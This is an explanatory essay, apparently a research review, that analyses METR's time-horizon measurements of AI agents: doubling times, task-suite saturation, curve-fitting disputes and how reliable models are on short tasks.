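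METR's figures imply that a shared slope puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours instead of 12. A shared slope also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model, whereas in METR's data file it varies from about four to about ten. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, no better than that of older models, and The Decoder concluded that its strength lay mainly in longer tasks. With a shared slope, this pattern would disappear, because the method treats such differences between models as noise. The later figure of 49 minutes suggests that much of the pattern was noise.

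METR notes that nearly all of these alternatives give results within the published confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. When it left out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of RE-Bench tasks accounted for most of that drop. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded almost every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

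### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. If the best model's horizon is one hour, and 300 days later the best model's horizon is four hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 150 days. With a dozen models, the points don't lie exactly on one line, so METR uses linear regression to find the closest fit. It includes only models that were at or near the frontier when they were released, so that small, cheap models don't flatten the line.

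A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR does not assume this growth when it calculates the horizons, because the calculation does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential trend explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, while a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, fitted poorly. METR also considered a curve that eventually levels off, but the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth. Until growth slows, it is impossible to tell from the data whether or when it will level off.

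The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. For the models in the revised 2025 paper, it was 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way. The intervals for individual models' horizons often extend to half or double the estimate. A task suite that is too easy or too hard, or a uniform error in the human times, shifts all the horizons together and hardly affects the doubling time.

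The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. In METR's January figures for TH1.1, it was 196 days starting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while 89 days means about 17 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, says annual growth rose from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold since.

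If progress sped up in 2024, a trend line fitted to data since 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one and understates the current rate. But a line fitted only to data since 2024 is based on few models, so one unusually good or bad result near either end can tilt it. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and said they had little confidence in a trend drawn from those alone. Earlier in the work, they had measured only models from 2023 and 2024, and found a doubling time of about six months for the whole period and about three months for 2024 alone. That difference was one of their reasons for writing the SWAA questions, which let them extend the line back to 2019.

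But the early points are weak in other ways. GPT-2 could not run in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Its horizon therefore depends entirely on questions that take people seconds. Some of those are multiple-choice questions with a one in four chance of guessing correctly, which the logistic formula does not account for. Kwa and colleagues found that neither the zero scores nor leaving out guessing made a meaningful difference to the overall results. METR never tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so the 196-day figure combines their horizons on the old suite with newer models' horizons on the new one.

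Changing the task suite can also change the slope of the trend. The move to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the trend line, fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's, near the end, rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

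Such differences matter a great deal for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after the release of OpenAI's o1, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assuming a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would be about seven months later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later. METR's estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two depending on whether the trend starts in 2019 or 2024.

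## What have the measurements shown, and where do they stop working?

By METR's measurements, the longest time horizon of any AI model grew about 200-fold between March 2023 and February 2026, from three and a half minutes to about 12 hours. The next leading model was too strong for METR's task suite to measure properly, and METR replaced the suite in November 2026.

### From minutes to hours

The table gives 50% horizons on the TH1.1 suite for models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. METR published the first five in January 2026, before it corrected its curve-fitting mistake, and the last two date from after the correction.

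| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | – | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | – | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 20 minutes (TH1) | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 25 minutes (TH1) | Before |
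| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 27 minutes (TH1) | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | about 70 minutes | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | about 4 hours | After |

The correction makes little difference overall. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.5's fell 8%, from about 5.3 hours to about 4.9 hours.

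Time horizons grew unevenly. METR measured almost identical horizons for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, by Lee's account. Horizons therefore doubled three and a half times in the 21 months between the March version of GPT-4 and o1, or once every six months. They doubled a little over four times in the next 14 months, from o1 to Opus 4.6, or about once every three and a half months.

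Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which probably makes the contrast sharper. Most of the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 was in that range, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. The horizon grew faster from o1 to Opus 4.6, even though that growth was on longer tasks, where each doubling is harder to get.

The 80% horizons looked much less impressive in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 reached 25 minutes on the old suite, when the previous best was 20. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published that year, because one of its curves reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The reader did not expect any model released that year to do eight times better than GPT-5.

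The reader was right about 2025. Opus 4.5 came out in November with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same suite, or 49 minutes on the newer one after the correction. But Naam reports that Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, which was only months late on METR's own tasks. Naam's essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures badly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

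### Why the published doubling times differ

METR's January release gives doubling times for three periods and two suites. The 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gives them.

| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column because a later start leaves out more of the slow period. It also gets shorter across the lower two rows because the new suite widened the gap between GPT-4 and recent models. The 2019 row doesn't change because both its trend lines use the same early points, which span so many years that changes near the end hardly affect the slope.

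The new suite shortens the doubling time in the lower two rows by about a fifth. The starting year matters more, because a later start cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109 even on the old suite.

The March correction should lengthen the 89-day doubling time slightly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is six doublings above that. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would remove a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time by about 6%.

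To test whether growth really sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023: METR's horizon, Epoch's own index of general capability, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the results of the following six months. It then added the next result and repeated the test.

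On three of the four measures, including METR's, progress had clearly sped up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, so a trend line that starts in 2024 is based largely on reasoning models, while one that starts in 2019 mixes both kinds.

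Epoch does not claim to know that the written reasoning caused the change. In the same few months, AI companies also let models use more computing power per answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the two lines, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

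WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its data could easily fail to show an acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. An 89-day doubling time may therefore be about right for METR's tasks but much too short for work that is harder to check.

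A second acceleration may have followed. Naam reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal capability index and estimated that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Part of the rise also came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which would not have raised the longest horizon among available models.

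### Where TH1.1 ran out

METR released TH1.1 at the end of January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which reviewed that winter's work, already described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Attempts at the same task often all succeed or all fail, so repeated attempts add little information beyond five pass-or-fail results. If one model has a 50% chance of mastering any task of that length and a much better model has a 75% chance, the first will master at least four of the five about 19% of the time and the second about 63% of the time. A result of four out of five is therefore evidence for the stronger model, but it is far from ruling out the weaker one.

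The human times for most of the long tasks are also only estimates. METR's March analysis points out that about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the topics that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results. This alone often makes the results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. David Rein of METR warned readers about the figure, saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up in those months or whether the jump was a statistical artefact.

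A time horizon estimate can depend heavily on whether the benchmarks include tasks long enough for the model to fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measured how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does when it has to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The model got nearly everything right on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the collection contained few long ones, so there were few low scores to constrain the fitted curve, which gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The paper then added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour.

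The model had not changed. Neither figure is a reliable measurement, because the first lacks hard tasks and the second relies on invented results. METR's suite doesn't lack long tasks to that extent, but it has the same kind of problem.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, thinks the talk of a broken chart is exaggerated. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he grants that Mythos Preview basically solves METR's tasks, but only by a 50% success standard. He argues that the suite would still have plenty of room to measure progress if METR required 80% success, and even more at 95%.

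He has a point about 80%, since a four-hour horizon falls well inside the range the suite covers, with harder tasks above it. But Opus 4.6's 80% horizon depended even more on the choice of method than its 50% horizon did. At 95%, the estimate would depend on a small number of failures on fairly short tasks, so a few faulty tasks could distort it. Raising the required success rate reduces the need for long tasks but makes the estimate depend more on the quality of the short ones.

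### The November 2026 update

METR's new suite, TH2, is part of the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds tasks that are more open-ended, according to the same report, including judgment tasks on which models did poorly.

The main result is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes the finding to the technology publication The Information. Horizons are doubling roughly every 110 days, or growing about tenfold per year.

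The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months, but Faisal and Newsroom America both say the original chart showed four, which makes 3.6 months (110 days) look like a slight acceleration. Four months is closer to the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023, and 110 days is slower than the 89 days it found for models since 2024. Comparisons between suites are rough, but these figures give no sign that horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

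A working week is a rounded figure, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the difference between 35 and 50 hours may not mean much. The figure does fit the earlier series. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by 1.7 doublings, or about one every four months, in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made in early 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster allowed for faster growth and predicted 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks of the forecast.

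The human times are likely to be the weakest part of any measurement at this length. At the $80 an hour in Witkin's example of METR's pay, a 40-hour week from one baseliner costs $3,200, plus a $1,600 bonus for succeeding. If three people succeed, three fail after a full week, and the fastest gets the extra bonus, one task costs about $27,000. METR spent a little over $150,000 on baselines for its entire original suite. At these costs, estimates are hard to avoid for the longest tasks. In METR's earlier work, about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time. For a task estimated at 40 hours, that is a range of 10 to 160 hours.

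Errors like these partly cancel out over many tasks, unless researchers misjudge all very long tasks in the same direction. Suppose tasks that METR counts as a week's work really take 20 hours. Astra's horizon would then be 20 hours too, and the doubling time since Opus 4.6 would be more than nine months instead of four. The doubling time since GPT-4 would change less, from about 4.4 months to about five. It was similarly stable in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The long-run trend can therefore hold despite a large error in the longest task times, but such an error would undermine a claim that progress sped up or slowed down in the past few months.

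Some people have tried to avoid testing models on long tasks by converting other scores into horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's capability index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These conversions assume that a relationship observed among weaker models still holds for stronger ones, so they can provide estimates where measurements are missing, but they can't confirm that the trend has continued.

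In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one participant suggests cheaper sources of data, such as AI judges trained to estimate how long tasks take, or records of people's ordinary work. The participant accepts that many of the new measures would not be in human hours. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon is over 200 hours.

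### What longer horizons imply about short tasks

In March 2025, when the longest time horizons were about an hour, METR reported success rates of almost 100% on tasks of less than four minutes. Horizons have since grown at least 12-fold, but success on those short tasks could rise by only a few percentage points.

A longer horizon provides some evidence about how reliably a model handles short steps. A 12-hour task contains 180 stretches of four minutes. If every stretch had to go right the first time, a model would need to be 99.6% reliable on each to have an even chance of finishing. Agents don't have to be that reliable, because they can run their code, notice that it fails and try again. A model can therefore have a long horizon because it rarely makes mistakes or because it is good at fixing them. Being good at fixing mistakes is less useful on a short task that allows only one answer.

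The fitted curve doesn't settle how reliable models are on short tasks either. Two models could have the same 50% horizon of 12 hours but different 80% horizons, one of 70 minutes and the other of 140. METR's formula predicts that the first will fail about 4% of four-minute tasks and the second about 1%. That is a big difference for someone deciding whether to check every piece of work.

The models with the longest horizons also do not always do best on the shortest tasks. According to a comment under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed every METR task shorter than a minute. Opus 4.5 did not, although it had the longer horizon on that suite, at 289 minutes compared with 173. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had odd failures on tasks of two seconds, two minutes and two hours. Opus 4.5 also succeeded on only a quarter of the tasks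 between two and four hours long, but on about half of those between four and 16 hours.

Some of this is chance, because there are so few tasks at each length. But when a model fails a two-second question and completes a day's work, something other than length caused the failure, so a trend in task length is little help in predicting when such failures will stop.

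## How reliable are models on short tasks?

The weakest version of the human-level claim is that models nearly always pass tasks that take experts minutes. METR's suite contains many such tasks, and METR publishes the outcomes of individual attempts. Researchers have used these outcomes to estimate how often models pass short tasks and to check whether they fail the same ones every time.

### Success rates by task length

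METR's charts show pass rates by task length as bars, but a fitted curve gives figures that are easier to compare. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's logistic curve to about 24,000 attempts at the TH1.1 tasks and listed a horizon and a slope for each leading model. Putting those numbers into the formula gives these success rates:

| Model | 50% horizon in Zhao's fit | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
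|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 99.6% | 98.2% | 93.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 99.0% | 96.9% | 91.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 98.1% | 95.7% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 99.0% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 91.3% |

On this evidence, the claim is roughly right for tasks of up to about four minutes, where these models fail 2 to 4% of the time, but wrong for half-hour tasks, where they fail 9 to 16% of the time.

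The order of the models is not very reliable. Zhao's procedure, which differs from METR's in several details, puts GPT-5.2 well above Opus 4.6, but METR had measured GPT-5.2's horizon at about half of Opus 4.6's. The models' success rates on short tasks are still within a few percentage points of one another, though their horizons differ almost fivefold. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, has the shortest horizon in the table and the highest success rate on one-minute tasks.

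Newer models probably do better. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the curve through those two points gives 99.6% success on four-minute tasks and 97% on half-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon is 32 hours and the 80% horizon is still four, the same formula gives 98.4% and 94%. Better performance on long tasks can therefore lower the estimated success rates on short ones, which is a reason not to rely on these estimates to the nearest percentage point.

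The shortest questions in the suite are also poorly suited to finding rare failures. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa acknowledges that they are lower in quality than some public benchmarks of easy questions. They were needed only to place early models on the trend line, and the line's slope barely changes whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, on tasks of various lengths. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed (12 attempts). o1 did this only twice, but gave up too early 16 times. For both models, about a fifth of the failures were mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning. Agents also struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback or required them to go looking for information, difficulties that have little to do with the task's length.

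### Why 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in two steps.

First, they replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. They required only that longer tasks never become easier on average. All 26 models share the same spline and differ only in ability. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model.

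Their second method uses item-response theory, which exam researchers use to estimate how difficult each question is from who answers it correctly. Each task now has its own difficulty. Part of that difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, modelled with the same kind of spline, part is shared across the task's family, and the rest is specific to the task. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and they clearly do in the results.

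Nguyen and Fithian tested both methods by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. Both methods were more accurate than METR's best alternative, the logistic curve with a shared slope, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published confidence intervals.

The spline is flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that passes half of all 3-minute tasks is already close to passing half of all 30-minute tasks. A slight gain in ability can therefore move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Above 30 minutes, a tenfold rise in the horizon takes a much larger gain in ability.

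If 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a model with a 30-minute horizon still fails a large share of the 3-minute ones. Models became reliable at both lengths at roughly the same time, as their ability rose well above the difficulty of tasks in this range.

For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves are nearly the same as the logistic curve, so the success rates in the table are probably close to correct. The true decline between 4 and 30 minutes may be more gradual than the formula shows.

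METR's ranking of models also holds up in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. Their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly. They object to treating equal steps on the chart as equal gains, and to assuming that the relation between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, where it could flatten or steepen again.

In other data, the time a task takes humans predicts a model's success even less well. OpenAI built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

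### The same tasks fail every time

A model with an 80% success rate on ten-minute tasks may have an 80% chance of passing each task, or it may always pass four-fifths of them and always fail the rest. METR's curve is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average success rate at each task length.

Repeated attempts can show whether a model fails unpredictably or always fails the same tasks. Suppose a model tries each task six times. If it has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, all six attempts will have the same result on only about 26% of tasks, and that result will nearly always be success. If it always passes some tasks and always fails the others, all six attempts will have the same result on every task.

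Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison for METR's data. If the logistic curve gave the right chance of success for every task and the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. So whether a model succeeds depends largely on the task, with an element of chance on tasks near the limit of its ability. GPT-5's split results on tasks of around two hours fit this pattern.

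The agreement between attempts could also come from faults in the computing setup, because METR launches many attempts together and one fault could make a whole batch fail. Zhao compared pairs of attempts from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no sign that attempts in the same batch agreed more. However, this test would usually have missed a modest effect.

Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of passing all four of its attempts at a task. This length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, a model would need an 84% chance of passing each attempt to have a 50% chance of passing all four. With the slopes in Zhao's fit, a typical recent model reaches 84% only on tasks about seven times shorter than its horizon. The gap Merlet Echavarría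 found is much smaller, so models are much more consistent across attempts at the same task than their average success rates suggest.

Models tend to either succeed or fail consistently on a given short task. An office that needs the same five-minute job done every day can test the model on it twenty times, and if all twenty attempts succeed, the model will probably keep succeeding. The published average of about 95% for such tasks is a poor guide to how reliably the model does that particular job. But an office that gives the model many different five-minute jobs will keep running into some that the model can't do.

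### The dispute over 80% horizons

If tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) calls them the typical and marginal horizons. The typical horizon is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model passes 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length.

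Above a 50% success rate, a model's time horizon is shorter when it is based on average success across tasks than when it is based on success on a typical task, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For example, a model might attempt three ten-minute tasks of different difficulty. Its odds of success on the middle task are 9 to 1, or 90%. The odds are 11 times better on the easy task, which makes 99%, and 11 times worse on the hard one, which makes 45%. The model's success rate is 90% on the typical task, but its average across the three is 78%. At a 50% success rate the effects cancel out, so the usual 50% horizons don't change.

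Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data and found that the typical and marginal 80% horizons differed by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. For the best models of early 2026, the marginal horizon was only about six minutes. Moss argued that METR's figures were close to the typical horizon and so overstated what models could do on a random task by roughly a factor of ten.

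People who work with METR disputed this in the comments. One replied that METR's curve is fitted to every attempt at every task of a given length, so the hard tasks already pull it down. That makes its 80% horizons closer to marginal than to typical. Moss conceded that calling them typical was wrong, but doubted that they were marginal.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. If a researcher guesses ten minutes for a task that really takes an hour, the task looks very hard for its length. Moss's model treats that error as real variation in difficulty, while the statistician's separates estimated times from measured ones. Moss agreed that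 this might explain the gap.

The claim that METR's own 80% horizons are ten times too long looks wrong, and Nguyen and Fithian's later results are further evidence against it. Their second method gives each task its own difficulty and then averages over all of them, as Moss recommends. For the strongest models, the resulting curves are close to the logistic ones. Moss's distinction is still sound, and people should be wary of any 80% horizon from a statistical model that leaves out the averaging.

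### Does the risk of failure grow during a task?

The other main disagreement is about why success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible answer, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. A long task has more minutes, so there are more chances to fail. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, and the 50% horizon becomes the agent's half-life:

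p = 0.5^(t/h)

The formula is p = 0.5^(t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's 50% horizon. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as his example, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A 118-minute task is two half-lives long, so the model has a 25% chance of success. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate, t = h × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 59 × 0.322, or 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured. The 99% horizon is 59 × 0.0145 minutes, or about 51 seconds.

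The rule is consistent with treating a task as a chain of steps in which one failed step fails the whole task. It also explains why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate is constant using a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model the lifetimes of machines and patients. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk of failure is constant, above 1 if it grows with time, and below 1 if it falls. The shape was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest. It was about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners, and Hamilton took this as a sign that people recover from their mistakes better than models do.

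In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted that the risk of failure at each moment probably falls as a task proceeds. For a given 50% horizon, a falling risk means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than a constant risk would. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, a model with a 59-minute horizon passes 87% of four-minute tasks, compared with 95% under the half-life formula, which assumes constant risk. Its 99% horizon is three seconds instead of 51.

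However, the Weibull curve fits no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven models. The two curves are nearly the same for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is, but differ outside that range. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and the data don't show which is right.

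The risk of failure may also seem to fall over time only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. The risk is constant within each group, but across both groups 25% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes, 17% of the rest fail in the next ten, then 11%, then 6%. The overall risk falls because attempts at hard tasks fail sooner, leaving mostly attempts at easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. He also pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern, so the low human figure may reflect METR's mix of baseliners rather than any skill at recovering from errors.

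Zhao proved that we can't tell from the success curve whether the risk falls, stays constant or rises. Given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks, any of the three could produce a logistic curve as shallow as those of most recent models. No amount of further data on single attempts would help distinguish them.

Repeated attempts at a task can show whether the risk of failure per minute changes during the task. If the risk is constant, passing a 30-minute task twice should be as likely as passing a 60-minute task once, because both require getting through 60 minutes at the same level of risk. If the risk falls during a task, two passes at 30 minutes should be as likely as one pass at some length above 60 minutes, because each attempt repeats the risky opening. If the risk rises, the matching task should be shorter than 60 minutes.

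In METR's data, the leading models' matching lengths ranged from about 38 to 50 minutes, which points to a rising risk. None of Zhao's main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely on the falling-risk side. For the five leading models on METR's older suite, the intervals based on attempts from different batches were all on the rising-risk side. Results on the newer suite were weaker. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

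Zhao's conclusion assumes that the attempts are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that the logistic curve is right. Interpreting the result as a growing risk within a task also assumes that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR's data can't test this because METR never gives agents the same task at two lengths. The same numbers would result if long tasks were harder for models than their human times suggest.

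An experiment that varies the length of one task avoids the problem. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models on artificial tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of points, finding each one only by inspecting the one before it. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded every time with chains of two or four steps, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. If its risk of failure per step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen. Across all the long attempts, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the attempt to 44% in the last third.

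Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after a mistake, which explains part of that fall, because many of the late errors were consequences of earlier ones. The models were also mostly small or old, and current ones are much better at fixing their mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a model can always succeed at a very short task and almost always fail at a slightly longer version that would probably still take a person only minutes.

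The debate matters for short tasks because it affects whether dividing up the work helps. If the risk of failure builds up as an agent works, breaking a two-hour job into ten-minute pieces and checking each one should make the work more reliable. But if the failures come from particular pieces that the model can't do at all, a person will still have to do those.

### What 95% and 99% would take

Kwa and colleagues wrote that their data were too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%. Later work supports this, as different ways of fitting similar results give recent models success rates anywhere from the low to the high 90s, in percent, on tasks of about four minutes. A claim of roughly 95% is reasonable for the kind of software tasks METR uses, provided it refers to an average over many different tasks. A claim of 99% at any length over a minute depends mostly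 on which curve is fitted, and checking it directly would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length.

Marcus argues that the 50% success threshold is a basic defect of the measure, because unreliability is the central problem with generative AI and a chart based on that threshold does not address it at all. A reader of his essay added that a 50% success rate can be excellent or disastrous, depending on how the output is used. A programmer who checks every result can keep the good ones and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to its customers cannot.

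METR responds that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon, and Kwa says the same in response to complaints about the human times. A 50% success rate is the easiest to estimate, and using a different rate seemed to make little difference to the trend. In the revised 2025 paper, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa acknowledges in the note that they are not fully independent, and a change in a model's results on long tasks can also shift its 80% horizon. But the main reply is fair, because measuring how quickly horizons double doesn't require a high success rate or knowing when models will reach one.

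Marcus is right that a long time horizon does not prove that models have mastered short tasks, and they could still be far from doing so. Under Ord's half-life formula, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a difference of six doublings. If horizons double every four months and the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape, models will reach 99% on tasks of a given length about two years after they reach 50%. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1,200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or ten doublings, and the wait is nearly three and a half years.

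## Do models beat experts who get the same time or money?

Pass rates alone can't show whether models do short tasks as well as experts, and few researchers have given both the same task lasting only minutes. In one large test, AI was more persuasive than people. Most other comparisons use research problems that take hours or days, and the winner has depended on how much time or money each side had.

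### Changing minds in a quarter of an hour

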